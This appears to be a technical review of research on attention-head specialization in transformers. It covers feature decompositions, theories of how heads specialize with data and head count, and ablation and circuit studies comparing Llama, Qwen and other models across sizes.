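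In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) divide the space where a head compares queries and keys into low-dimensional subspaces. A head gives a high score when features in the query and the key align within one of these subspaces. They identified subspaces for semantic categories in language models, which suggests that a category can occupy a small portion of a head. Tools of this kind are also becoming easier to use. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets visitors trace computations through the attention of Qwen3-1.7B, using replacement models from the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa.

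### Heads or features as the unit of analysis

If one head carries several features and one feature draws on several heads, looking for a colour head may be the wrong way to test whether a model localizes colour. A larger model could spread colour over eight heads that also carry other features, so that no head passes a specificity test. Removing one direction from their combined output might still remove colour and leave everything else intact, as it does in the worked example.

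Studying features can also explain more than studying heads. When Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John, they identified the heads that signal a repeated name, but not exactly what the signal about its position contained. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 suggesting that it contained whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". They tested this by inserting attention outputs from altered prompts into the model. When the altered prompts had new names and added filler text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of the correct name's lead over the other name, measured relative to zero ablation. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

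One argument for studying heads is that the architecture defines them, so every transformer has them and ablating one requires no training. Learned features depend on the tool used to extract them. The autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2B recovered only 75% of the loss, and 66% of its sampled features were interpretable. He et al. report that most of their Lorsa units are inactive, and in one comparison about 11% of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained.

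The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Anthropic's 2023 notes raise the question of how to find all the features without splitting a true one into many parts. A small dictionary might contain one colour feature, while a larger dictionary for the same model might contain separate features for red and blue. A researcher who used a larger dictionary for a larger model could mistake this split for an effect of model size. Luger and colleagues see a related problem in methods that give each feature one output direction, including Lorsa and sparse autoencoders. Under these methods, a head that copies any word it reads becomes hundreds of features, although one function might describe it better.

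Small units do not always correspond to concepts either. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa units together retrieve the first number, though no unit represents 36 on its own. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

There is evidence that heads are real units of computation, at least in how they select words. When He and colleagues replaced a layer's heads with other units, they could reduce each unit's output to one dimension. But performance fell sharply when the units had fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads, or when the layer had fewer separate sets of query and key weights than it had original heads.

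The most serious objection to using features as the unit of analysis is that the localization they show is partly a product of the method, since training pushes a sparse autoencoder to describe every output with few features. Interventions on the model can provide independent evidence, as they did for "and". The share of a feature's strength that comes from each head then helps relate features to heads. If a colour feature passes an intervention test, colour is localized as a direction. It is also localized in a head if that head supplies nearly all of the feature's strength, but not if eight heads contribute equally.

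## What makes heads specialise during training

Training determines whether a feature such as colour ends up in one head or spreads over eight. Nobody can work out this process mathematically for a full language model, so theorists study much simpler attention layers where they can. They use the results to predict what happens when a designer adds heads or training data, and researchers have tested some of these predictions in small transformers.

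### Finding one informative token

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, give an attention layer a single job, which is to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. Each token is a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal built from F hidden directions:

signal = θ₁k₁* + θ₂k₂* + … + θ_F k_F*

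The directions k* are the same in every sequence, while the weights θ can vary between sequences. The layer has to output the informative token and learn the directions from examples.

Each head has one trainable vector. The head takes the dot product of this vector with every token, turns these dot products into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The layer then averages the outputs of its heads. It has no output matrix or feed-forward block, so its success depends entirely on where the heads attend.

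Suppose there are two directions, with θ₁ always equal to 1 and θ₂ equal to +2 or −2 at random. The table shows the average score that three possible heads give the informative token. Noise tokens score 0 on average.

| Head's vector | Score when θ₂ = +2 | Score when θ₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| k₁* | 1 | 1 |
| k₁* + k₂* | 3 | −1 |
| k₁* − k₂* | −1 | 3 |

Two identical heads aligned with k₁* can use the constant direction, but their scores are only slightly above the noise. The layer needs one head for each sign to use the direction that flips. In this model, specialization means the heads align differently with the hidden directions.

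### Specialization in stages

Sagitova and colleagues calculated how the heads change during training when D is very large. At first, all heads move together towards the average signal (k₁* in the example), which takes a short time that does not depend on D. The heads differ only by tiny random amounts left over from initialization, which grow exponentially until the heads split along the direction that flips. The time before the split grows with the logarithm of D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads started to learn the constant direction at about time 1 and split at about time 10.

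When several directions have varying weights, the heads learn them one after another, starting with the direction whose weight varies most. The heads do not always divide evenly among the directions at first, but misplaced heads can switch to another direction later in training, which lowers the error.

Ablations of a small transformer show a similar pattern. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of a model's 16 heads before, during and after a sharp transition in training. Before the transition, zeroing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Midway, zeroing one first-layer head raised it by 1.41 nats, and zeroing each of the other three in that layer raised it by 1.0 to 1.3. After the transition, the increase was 3.1 to 3.7 nats for each of the four. The head with the largest effect midway was probably the first to specialise,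 but by the end the whole first layer had become essential. The paper acknowledges that zero ablation may exaggerate these effects.

### The cost of surplus heads

Because an ordinary head must always attend to something, a head with nothing to find adds noise. Suppose the signal is either k₁* or −k₁*, and the layer has one head for each. If the signal is strong, one head attends almost entirely to the informative token and the other avoids it. In a sequence of five tokens, the second head might spread its attention evenly over the four noise tokens. The layer's average then gives a weight of ½ to the informative token and ⅛ to each noise token. The correct weights are 1 and 0, so the squared error is

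(1 − ½)² + 4 · (⅛)² ≈ 0.31

A stronger signal cannot push this error below 0.25, because one of the two heads always misses the token. Sagitova and colleagues prove more generally that when the signal can reverse direction, the error of an ordinary softmax layer stays above some positive level whatever vectors the heads learn. Giving each head a fixed weight in the average does not solve the problem, because which head is wrong depends on the sequence.

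Changing the softmax does help. One variant, softmax-1, adds a learned constant to the denominator, much as DeepSeek's V4 models do:

weightⱼ = v · exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(scoreᵢ))

If all of a head's scores are low, the constant dominates and the head outputs almost nothing. The factor v scales up the other heads to compensate. With this change, the error can approach zero as the signal becomes stronger.

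Sagitova and colleagues also propose Bayes-softmax, which normalises the scores over all heads together, so that the head with the clearest match dominates the output. If the signal has a finite number of possible values, one head per value is enough to reach the lowest error any method could achieve. Adding more heads neither improves nor worsens the result.

The choice of softmax also affects what each head learns. With an ordinary softmax, each head learns a combination of the hidden directions, such as k₁* + k₂* − k₃*, rather than a single direction. Three directions give eight such combinations, so a layer with eight heads has one head per combination, and every head carries all three features. This differs from superposition caused by a shortage of units, since there are more heads than features. With Bayes-softmax, the heads tend to learn single directions instead. When the signals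 were images of handwritten digits and the layer had ten heads, an ordinary softmax produced heads that mixed several digits, while Bayes-softmax produced heads with clearly distinct digit patterns. So even in a model built for specialization, having enough heads does not guarantee one concept per head.

Redundant heads are harmful in some theoretical models but not in others. Sagitova and colleagues contrast their results with models of in-context linear regression, where attention infers a linear rule from examples in the prompt and the effect of redundant heads vanishes in the limit.

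Real transformers are probably closer to the harmless case. A surplus head can produce almost no output by attending to the first token, its output matrix can shrink its contribution, and later layers can filter out the rest. The single-layer theory is more useful as a reason to expect that attention normalization affects how heads specialise. Comparing a model that can switch heads off with a larger one that cannot could therefore confuse the effect of normalization with that of size.

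### How much data specialization needs

The amount of training data may matter as much as the number of heads. To isolate its effect, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models from scratch on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long, taken from books and Wikipedia. Each model had 4 layers of 8 heads and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They trained five models on each dataset, with different random seeds, and evaluated each model at the point in training when its loss on separate validation texts was lowest.

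They looked for heads that link words to their grammatical parents. In "The old dog barked", the parent of "dog" is "barked". For every word in 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences, they checked whether the other word with the most attention was its parent. A model's score was the share of parents that its best single head correctly identified.

The score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the loss on validation texts also changed abruptly there. On small datasets, the models started to memorise the training texts before they developed syntactic heads. On large enough datasets, the heads appeared suddenly during training and the loss dropped at the same time. The five runs differed most near the dataset size where the heads emerged. A smaller experiment, with two seeds, showed the same jump at four learning rates, but the amount of data needed for syntactic heads to appear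 depended on the learning rate.

The experiment is good evidence that data can determine whether a specialised head forms. But it measures only attention, not whether the model needs the head. The score also uses only the best head, so a model with one syntactic head can score as high as one with ten duplicates.

#### Samples per dimension

To explain the jump, Catteau and colleagues return to the single-location model, but train it repeatedly on a fixed set of N sequences. Each head has D numbers to learn, so the relevant quantity is the ratio

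α = N / D

In the limit where N and D grow together, specialization begins at a definite value of α. The test error has a kink at that value, as in a phase transition in physics.

In one special case, a short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Training also includes a penalty of strength λ that keeps the heads' vectors small. Let m be the alignment of the heads with a hidden direction. When m is near zero and the penalty is strong, the quantity that training minimises is approximately

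constant + ½ (λ − αC) m²

Here C measures how quickly the error falls as the heads start to align. If αC is below λ, any alignment makes the total worse and the heads stay unspecialised. Above it, alignment pays off, so the threshold is

α = λ / C

The same constant, C, determines how fast heads specialise when every training step uses new data. The alignment then grows in proportion to exp(Cτ), where τ is training time, so when C is small, specialisation takes a long time and needs a lot of data. Catteau and colleagues therefore suggest that sudden changes during ordinary training may reflect thresholds in the amount of data.

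Heads recover strong features first and weaker ones only as data increases. Under a strong penalty, the amount of data needed for the first feature to emerge is inversely proportional to the variance of its weight, so a feature with half the variance needs twice as much data. A rare concept has low variance because its weight is usually zero. If one concept appears in every text and another is just as strong but appears in only one text in a hundred, the rare one has a hundredth of the variance and would need about a hundred times as much data. If this applies to language, models would develop heads for common grammatical relations long before heads for specialised areas of meaning.

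The BERT experiment doesn't confirm this order. Catteau and colleagues examined the four most frequent grammatical relations separately, and all four emerged at about the same dataset size. They did find an order in a transformer trained on artificial text, where the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the last. The model used more of the groups as the dataset grew. The four grammatical relations in the BERT experiment may be too similar in frequency to separate, or they may depend on one another. Nobody has run the same test on areas of meaning.

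#### Heads that differ without specialising

The theory predicts an intermediate phase when the penalty on large vectors is weak, and this phase matters for measuring specialization. The table describes two heads in the model with one constant direction and one that flips.

| Phase | Distance between the heads' vectors | Alignment with the flipping direction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 for both |
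| Different but unspecialised | Above 0 | 0 for both |
| Specialised | Above 0 | Equal and opposite |

In the intermediate phase, each head fits different chance patterns in the training sample. The heads have different vectors and therefore different attention patterns, but neither has learned anything about the flipping direction. This solution can also delay specialization, so the layer needs more data before its heads learn the real feature. The results depend on a method from statistical physics that no one has proved valid for this model, but they agreed with simulations in several thousand dimensions.

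Low similarity between attention patterns is poor evidence of specialisation, because heads can also differ by fitting accidents in the training sample. Comparing the patterns on new texts would not rule this out, since two heads with different vectors would still attend differently there. A better check is to retrain the model on another sample from the same source. Specialised heads should learn the same features again, whereas heads that fitted accidents should change with the sample. Ablation on new texts would also help, because removing a head that fitted accidents should not selectively harm the model's handling of one real concept.

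It is unclear how often this phase occurs in language models. Even with 60,000 sequences, each small BERT model trained on every sequence about 43 times over a full training run. Large language models usually train on far more varied text with less repetition, so their heads have less opportunity to fit chance patterns. Rare concepts could be an exception, because the training data may contain only a few examples of them.

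### Dividing a fixed budget among more heads

Heads may also divide work because one wide head mixes up the relations it has to store. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* studies this with m items, each with one correct partner. A layer must give each item's partner a higher score than any other item in the text. The limited resource is the total key dimension, the number of heads h times the width dₖ of each head's keys.

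If the residual stream had at least m dimensions, every item could have its own direction and one head would be enough. With fewer dimensions, the items' vectors overlap, and a query for one item also partly matches the keys meant for others. The study analyses a layer in which each head handles B of the items. The score for a correct pair is about dₖ, while the interference is about

(B / d) · √(dₖ log m)

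where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. For the correct pair to stand out, dₖ must grow in proportion to (B/d)² log m. If h heads share the items equally, then B = m/h, and the total budget needed is proportional to

h · dₖ ∝ (m/d)² · log m / h

Doubling the number of heads halves the required budget. But each head needs a minimum width of about log m to distinguish its own items, so the reduction stops at about m/d heads. With m = 6,144 items and d = 768 dimensions, that limit is 8 heads. In units of log m and ignoring constants, the required budget is 64 for one head, 32 for two, 16 for four and 8 for eight. With sixteen heads it rises back to 16, because each head still needs the minimum width.

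This calculation covers one way of building the layer and doesn't rule out a better single-head design, but experiments support the general pattern. The study trained a full one-layer transformer on 6,144 common tokens with frozen word embeddings from GPT-2. The model had to recall a token's stored partner and then find which token the prompt paired with that partner. It never had to attend to more than one position. At every total key dimension tested, from 64 to 512, splitting the dimensions among several heads gave better accuracy than using a single head. At 256 and above, some single-head models failed completely and the others stayed near 81% accuracy. Four or eight heads usually worked best, but splitting the smallest total, 64, into eight heads of 8 dimensions each hurt accuracy.

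The argument explains why heads would divide relations among themselves, but not why they would divide them by meaning. In the construction, any partition of the items into equal groups works, so one head could handle "red", "Peru" and "Tuesday". Real word vectors for related concepts are similar, which might lead a model to group them in one head, or might cause more interference if it did. The theory assumes random vectors, so it doesn't predict which of these effects to expect.

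It also does not directly predict what happens in larger language models. Developers usually keep the width of each head roughly constant and add more heads, which increases the total width instead of dividing a fixed width among more heads. Larger models also have wider residual streams, which reduces interference, but they presumably learn more relations, which increases it.

### What happens when designers add heads

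Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, tested the effect of dividing a fixed width among more heads. They trained small language models on school materials and varied the number of heads while keeping the model's total width at 512. To measure specialization, they averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts and calculated

distinctness = average over pairs of heads of (1 − cosine similarity)

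The table gives three of their five settings. Entropy measures how widely the heads spread their attention.

| Heads | Width of each head | Validation loss | Distinctness | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2.86 | 0.42 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.1 |

Kerce and Fox conclude that more heads can improve both performance and specialization. However, distinctness measures only how much attention patterns differ, so it could also be high for heads that haven't learned separate features. Part of the rise in distinctness may come from the fall in entropy that accompanied it, because two heads that each focus on a few positions are less likely to overlap. Averaging over texts also makes the measure insensitive to meaning. A colour head and a country head attend to words that can occur anywhere in a text, so their average patterns could look alike even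 if the heads never attended to the same word.

The gain in performance is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, a six-head model with what appears to be the same design and training has a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.84 for the six-head model in this experiment. Kerce and Fox do not explain the gap, which is six times as large as the improvement from 4 to 16 heads. Their architecture also keeps the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks in separate streams and restricts how heads can combine information, so the results may not apply to ordinary transformers.

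Developers of large models have found that extra heads help only modestly. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares models that have as many heads per layer as layers with models that have twice as many heads. With the same number of training tokens, doubling the heads lowered the validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. But for a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 to 128 heads per layer would have increased the computation needed to run Kimi K2 by 83%. Moonshot chose 64 heads in each of 61 layers, whereas DeepSeek-V3, a similar model with the same number of layers, has 128 per layer.

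Moonshot kept roughly the same ratio in a later model, *Kimi K3*, whose model card lists 96 heads per layer and 93 layers.

Other work also suggests that extra heads have diminishing returns. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) describes loss as a power of the number of heads plus a constant, and finds that using fewer heads saves more when texts are long. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), which uses an unusual attention mechanism, compares heads of 8 to 64 dimensions at several model sizes and finds that the loss penalty for fewer, wider heads shrinks as models grow. It therefore uses 64 dimensions for its main models, even though this lowers accuracy on a retrieval test at 309 million parameters.

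Additional heads can reduce the loss only slightly without being duplicates. Suppose colour words make up 0.5% of tokens, and a new colour head reduces the loss on each of them by 0.5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.0025 nats, or less than 0.2% of a total loss of 1.5. An improvement of 0.5% to 1.2% could therefore come from three to seven heads of this kind, or from thousands of heads that each help slightly. Moonshot did not report what the additional heads do, and it chose 64 heads more because of the cost of running the model than because of any finding about specialization.

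### Applying the theory to deep models

Staged specialization is the prediction most likely to hold in deep transformers, because heads change abruptly during training in BERT and in models with induction heads, as well as in theory. It is much less certain that specialization depends on the ratio of data to dimension. If it does, doubling a model's width without adding data could prevent some heads from specialising, even though the larger model has more heads. Catteau and colleagues varied only the data, keeping the width at 512, and propose repeating the experiment at other model sizes.

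Such a threshold might still matter for rare concepts in large models. The largest dataset in the BERT experiment had 7.7 million tokens, or 15,000 per dimension of the residual stream. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 7,168 dimensions, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is about 2.2 billion tokens per dimension, more than 100,000 times the BERT figure. By this rough comparison, large models should have ample data to develop heads for common grammatical relations. A concept that occurs in one text in a million could still have too little data if the requirement rises in proportion to rarity, as it does in the solvable model. If so, models trained on more data would develop heads for progressively rarer concepts, but no experiment has tested this.

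Depth complicates these predictions. In the single-location model, the hidden directions are present in the input from the start. In a deep transformer, a later head may depend on features that earlier layers have not yet learned, so it could specialise late even if its concept is common. Feed-forward blocks may also learn a concept before any head does, which would reduce the benefit of a head specialising in it. The single-layer theories include neither effect, so they cannot predict how many semantic heads a larger model will have or which layers will contain them.

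## Comparisons across sizes of language models

If transformers concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads as they grow, removing the most important few should hurt a large model more than a small one. Bair and colleagues removed five heads per capability from six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models localize capabilities more strongly, but their results give this little support. The results are better evidence of a different change with size, which is that in the larger Llama models, heads chosen on one test of a skill also matter for another test of the same skill.

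### Searching for important heads with few evaluations

Testing heads one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations for Llama 3.1 8B. A more thorough search removes the most important head, retests the others without it, and repeats until it has found five, which takes about 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 or 200 because they used compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are close to zero.

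Researchers ablate one random set of heads at a time and measure the model's accuracy without it. If accuracy collapses without heads 3, 5 and 8 and without heads 2, 5 and 7, but stays normal without heads 2, 3 and 8, then head 5 is the likely cause, even though nobody has ablated it alone.

For the general case, let φᵢⱼ be 1 if run i ablates head j and 0 if it does not. The method assumes

accuracyᵢ = b + Σⱼ φᵢⱼ xⱼ + noise

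where b is the accuracy of the intact model and xⱼ is the change from removing head j. With 1,024 unknowns and only 100 runs, infinitely many solutions fit the data. A regression method called Lasso chooses among them by minimising

(1/2M) Σᵢ (accuracyᵢ − b − Σⱼ φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs. The second term penalises every nonzero xⱼ, which pushes most of them to zero. The five heads with the most negative values become the heads for the task.

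In theory, finding k important heads among N takes a number of runs proportional to k log(N/k). For five important heads, that number rises by less than a third from a model with 512 heads to one with 1,920, so the search needs few additional runs as models grow.

For mathematics and code, Bair and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 questions in each run, then ablated the five chosen heads together and tested the model on the full dataset. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the heads chosen by a 100-run search lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 48.4 percentage points. The drop was 47.9 points for heads chosen by single ablations, 55.4 for heads chosen by the thorough search, and 6.0 on average for five random heads.

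Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for about 35 points of the loss in this model. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already described both. When the model does a calculation, L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second. These mathematics heads therefore seem to specialize in a step of an algorithm, fetching the numbers for a calculation, rather than in an area of meaning.

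### Do larger models lose more?

Bair and colleagues tested mathematics (GSM8K), code (MBPP), swearing and rhyming. They measured swearing by counting the swear words in a model's answers to 12 prompts that ask for them. The table shows the loss in percentage points after ablating five heads, with the loss as a share of the intact model's score in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
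|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 (69%) | 6.9 (21%) | 73.0 (73%) | 32.7 (79%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 (62%) | 10.4 (23%) | 36.0 (36%) | 20.1 (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 (52%) | 11.7 (20%) | 80.0 (80%) | 18.3 (28%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.7 (50%) | 49.0 (91%) | 21.8 (22%) | 17.4 (60%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 (73%) | 34.9 (93%) | 61.2 (61%) | 27.7 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0 (100%) | 32.6 (33%) | 30.1 (53%) |

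Testing four capabilities in two model families gives eight series of three models each. The loss in score, in percentage points, rises with every step in size in only two series, code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. The largest model loses more percentage points than the smallest in five of the eight. It loses a larger share of its original score in four, the number we would expect if size made no difference.

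The two measures give different results because the models start from different scores. Llama 3.2 1B solves only 32.9% of the GSM8K problems when intact, so losing 22.8 points removes over two thirds of its score. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 78.5% and keeps nearly half of its score after losing 40.6 points. The 8B model therefore looks more dependent on its five heads than the 1B model does when the loss is measured in points, but less dependent when it is measured as a share of the original score.

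The baseline of Qwen2.5 14B looks wrong. The intact model scores 45.8% on GSM8K, compared with 82.6% for the 7B version and 63.5% for the 3B version, yet it beats both on all four general benchmarks. A problem with the format of its answers is a more likely explanation than poor arithmetic. If so, its GSM8K results may be weak evidence of how it does mathematics. The same may be true of its results on code, where the intact model also scores below both smaller models.

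The results also vary widely between repetitions of the search, and each figure is an average over only three random seeds. For swearing in Qwen2.5 14B, the average is 32.6 points and the standard deviation over seeds is 30.2. On GSM8K the standard deviation is between 4 and 10 points in every model, so the 0.2-point difference between the 3B and 8B Llama models is too small to be meaningful. Variation between seeds cannot explain the drop from 60.5 to 23.3 between Qwen's 7B and 14B models, but the strange baseline might. The seeds change only the search, and there is one trained model at each size, so it is unknown how much the results would differ between two training runs of the same model.

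### How five heads and a linear model affect the comparison

Five heads are 1% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and about 0.3% of those in Qwen2.5 14B. Suppose mathematics depended on 1% of the heads in a model of any size, and each of those heads contributed equally. It would then depend on 19 heads in the 14B model, and removing five would do much less damage than in the 1B model. Mathematics would involve more heads in the larger model but the same share of the total, so whether it counts as less localized there depends on which measure is used.

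Bair and colleagues chose to remove five heads because they think that the drop in score levels off as more heads are removed and that fewer than five usually matter. Their evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where the drop has not levelled off by the fifth head. In one run, removing one to five mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1, 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 points. The fifth head added 8.8 points, more than any head after the first. The search may have ranked the fifth head too low, or some of these heads may partly replace one another, so that the full effect appears only when several are removed.

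The result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers search. When they increased the runs on Llama 3.1 8B from 100 to 300, the average loss on GSM8K grew from 40.6 to 52.4 points. The main comparison used 100 runs for GSM8K on the 8B Llama and the two larger Qwen models, but 200 on the other three models, so it probably understates the losses in the larger models. An equally thorough search of every model might therefore show a trend that this table does not.

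A more basic limitation comes from the assumption that the effects of removing heads add up. In the 100-run search on Llama 3.1 8B, each run ablated 2% of the heads. If the sets are otherwise random, the expected number of runs in which two particular heads are both missing is

100 · 0.02² = 0.04

If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing only one has no effect, and the search would almost never remove both at once. It would therefore assign both a value near zero and give higher values to heads that have no substitute. If larger models have more backups and duplicates, the search will miss more of their important heads.

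Bair and colleagues compared their additive method with ProxySPEX, which also estimates interactions between heads. With 500 runs restricted to three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, ProxySPEX found five heads that lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points. With 300 runs over the whole model, the additive method found heads that lowered it by 41.1 points. Interactions seem to matter little for finding the strongest mathematics heads in this model. The comparison covers one task at one model size, so it does not show whether redundancy increases with scale.

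### Heads that matter for more than one test

The full results for the Llama models show a clearer difference between sizes. Bair and colleagues also tested the GSM8K heads on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations, and the MBPP heads on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K heads on GSM8K | GSM8K heads on Arithmetic | MBPP heads on MBPP | MBPP heads on HumanEval |
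|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 53.6 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 60.2 | 11.7 | 15.9 |

The five heads found on GSM8K word problems hardly affect plain calculations in the 1B model, but in the 3B and 8B models they affect plain calculations even more than they affect word problems. Consistent with this, a separate search on Arithmetic found two of the five GSM8K heads in each of the larger models, but none in the 1B model. For code, only the 8B model's heads clearly also affect the second benchmark.

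The Arithmetic results also help show whether the heads are specific to mathematics. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, while the general benchmarks only check which of several given answers the model rates most likely. A head needed for writing long answers could therefore be mistaken for a mathematics head. Arithmetic also uses given answers, so long answers cannot explain the large losses in the 3B and 8B models, though they could explain the losses in the 1B model.

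This suggests that larger models have heads for a skill where smaller ones have heads for a particular kind of question. But the evidence comes from three models in one family, and training may differ along with size because the 8B model is from Llama 3.1 and the other two are from Llama 3.2. The 1B model might also have good arithmetic heads that the search on GSM8K missed because the model fails most of those problems for other reasons.

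### Multiple-choice heads in the smaller Llama models

In one case, the smaller models depend more heavily on a single head. Bair and colleagues applied their search to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, one or two heads in the first layer dominated all three subjects. The table shows accuracy before and after removing one such head from each model. Guessing would give about 25% on the first four tests.

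| Test | 1B intact | 1B without L0H22 | 3B intact | 3B without L0H14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 45.9% | 24.6% | 60.4% | 23.7% |
| WMDP biology | 56.5% | 26.0% | 64.5% | 23.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 43.6% | 26.0% | 45.1% | 24.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 36.4% | 22.4% | 40.7% | 25.6% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 38.1% | 38.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K | 32.9% | 34.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% |

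Without this head, the models score no better than guessing on MMLU and WMDP, although their mathematics is intact. They can still answer the multiple-choice science questions in ARC Challenge, so the head cannot be necessary for scientific knowledge in general. A plausible explanation is that the evaluation uses the letter of the answer on MMLU and WMDP, but compares the wording of the answers on ARC. The head would then help the model connect an answer with its letter.

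Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed five heads chosen for each subject of WMDP, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. They suggest that heads for specific knowledge may emerge only in larger models, while smaller models use the same heads for a question format across subjects. The 8B results are weak evidence for knowledge heads, since removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy so little. The 8B model might also have several heads that match answers to letters, each able to do so when another is missing. The larger model would then have redundant heads, but a search that almost never removes any particular pair of heads together could not detect this.

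### Whole circuits are less specific than five heads

Five heads are a small part of what a model needs for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied whole circuits, meaning all the components, including feed-forward blocks, that contribute substantially to a behaviour. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, logic with true and false, completing sentences about two people such as Mary and John, questions about the colour of an object in a passage, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

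They paired each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, and estimated the importance of each component as

importance = (output on altered prompt − output on original prompt) · gradient

Here the gradient gives the change in the log-probability of the right answer for a small change in the component's output. Li and Subramani averaged the gradient over five points between the two prompts, because its value at a single point can be misleading. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components. They included a component in the task's circuit if it was kept for at least half of the examples.

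The circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of the components that mattered for one example belonged to the circuit for its task. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared two ablations for each task:

gap = loss from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points, so removing the circuit for addition harmed addition about as much as removing the circuit for an unrelated task. Relevance patching, a different way of calculating importance, gave a gap of 5.4 points. Mean ablation led to the same conclusion as zero ablation.

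Bair and colleagues found that removing five heads never lowered general benchmark scores by more than 3.7 points on average. This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's result, but the two studies removed very different components, even from the same model. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani's circuit for addition contains about 29 of the 672 heads and all 28 feed-forward blocks. A model without any feed-forward blocks could hardly do any task, so we can learn little about the heads from this circuit's low specificity. In the two Gemma 2 models, feed-forward blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits.

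Bair and colleagues also filtered out universal heads before choosing their five, while Li and Subramani kept every component that scored highly. All six circuits of Llama 3.2 3B share 17 components, of which 14 are feed-forward blocks and three are heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the start of the text. Another, L15H18, attends to whatever matters in the prompt, such as digits in addition and names in the sentences about two people. These heads serve many tasks, and Bair and colleagues would probably have excluded any whose removal did broad damage.

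The two studies agree on arithmetic. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For the five remaining tasks, the ablation harmed other tasks at least about as much as the target task. Arithmetic may therefore be unusually easy to separate from other capabilities, and generalising from it would be risky.

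The disagreement about those other capabilities is unresolved because Bair and colleagues mostly checked specificity on four general benchmarks, while Li and Subramani tested each task's circuit on every other task. Ablating only the heads in each circuit and testing all the tasks each time would help resolve it.

Circuits made of individual feed-forward neurons were much more specific than circuits made of whole components, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they were less consistent across examples. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for an example belonged to the task's circuit. Li and Subramani found a similar trade-off for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Studying smaller units can therefore reveal specificity that is not visible in whole components, but the units found differ from example to example.

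Their results do not show what happens as models grow, since the largest of their models has 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and distinct, but they did not test this. Two of their other results matter for anyone who does:

- The circuits that the two importance methods found for the same task shared, on average, 23% of their combined components. The circuits that the main method found for two different tasks shared 56%. A change of method can therefore matter more than a change of task.
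- In OLMo 2 1B, the consistency of circuits was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. Two models of different sizes may differ because one of them trained for longer.

### The same algorithm with more components

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) held the training data fixed by comparing Pythia models, which were all trained on 300 billion tokens. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their tasks included the sentences about Mary and John, and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a year after 1732.

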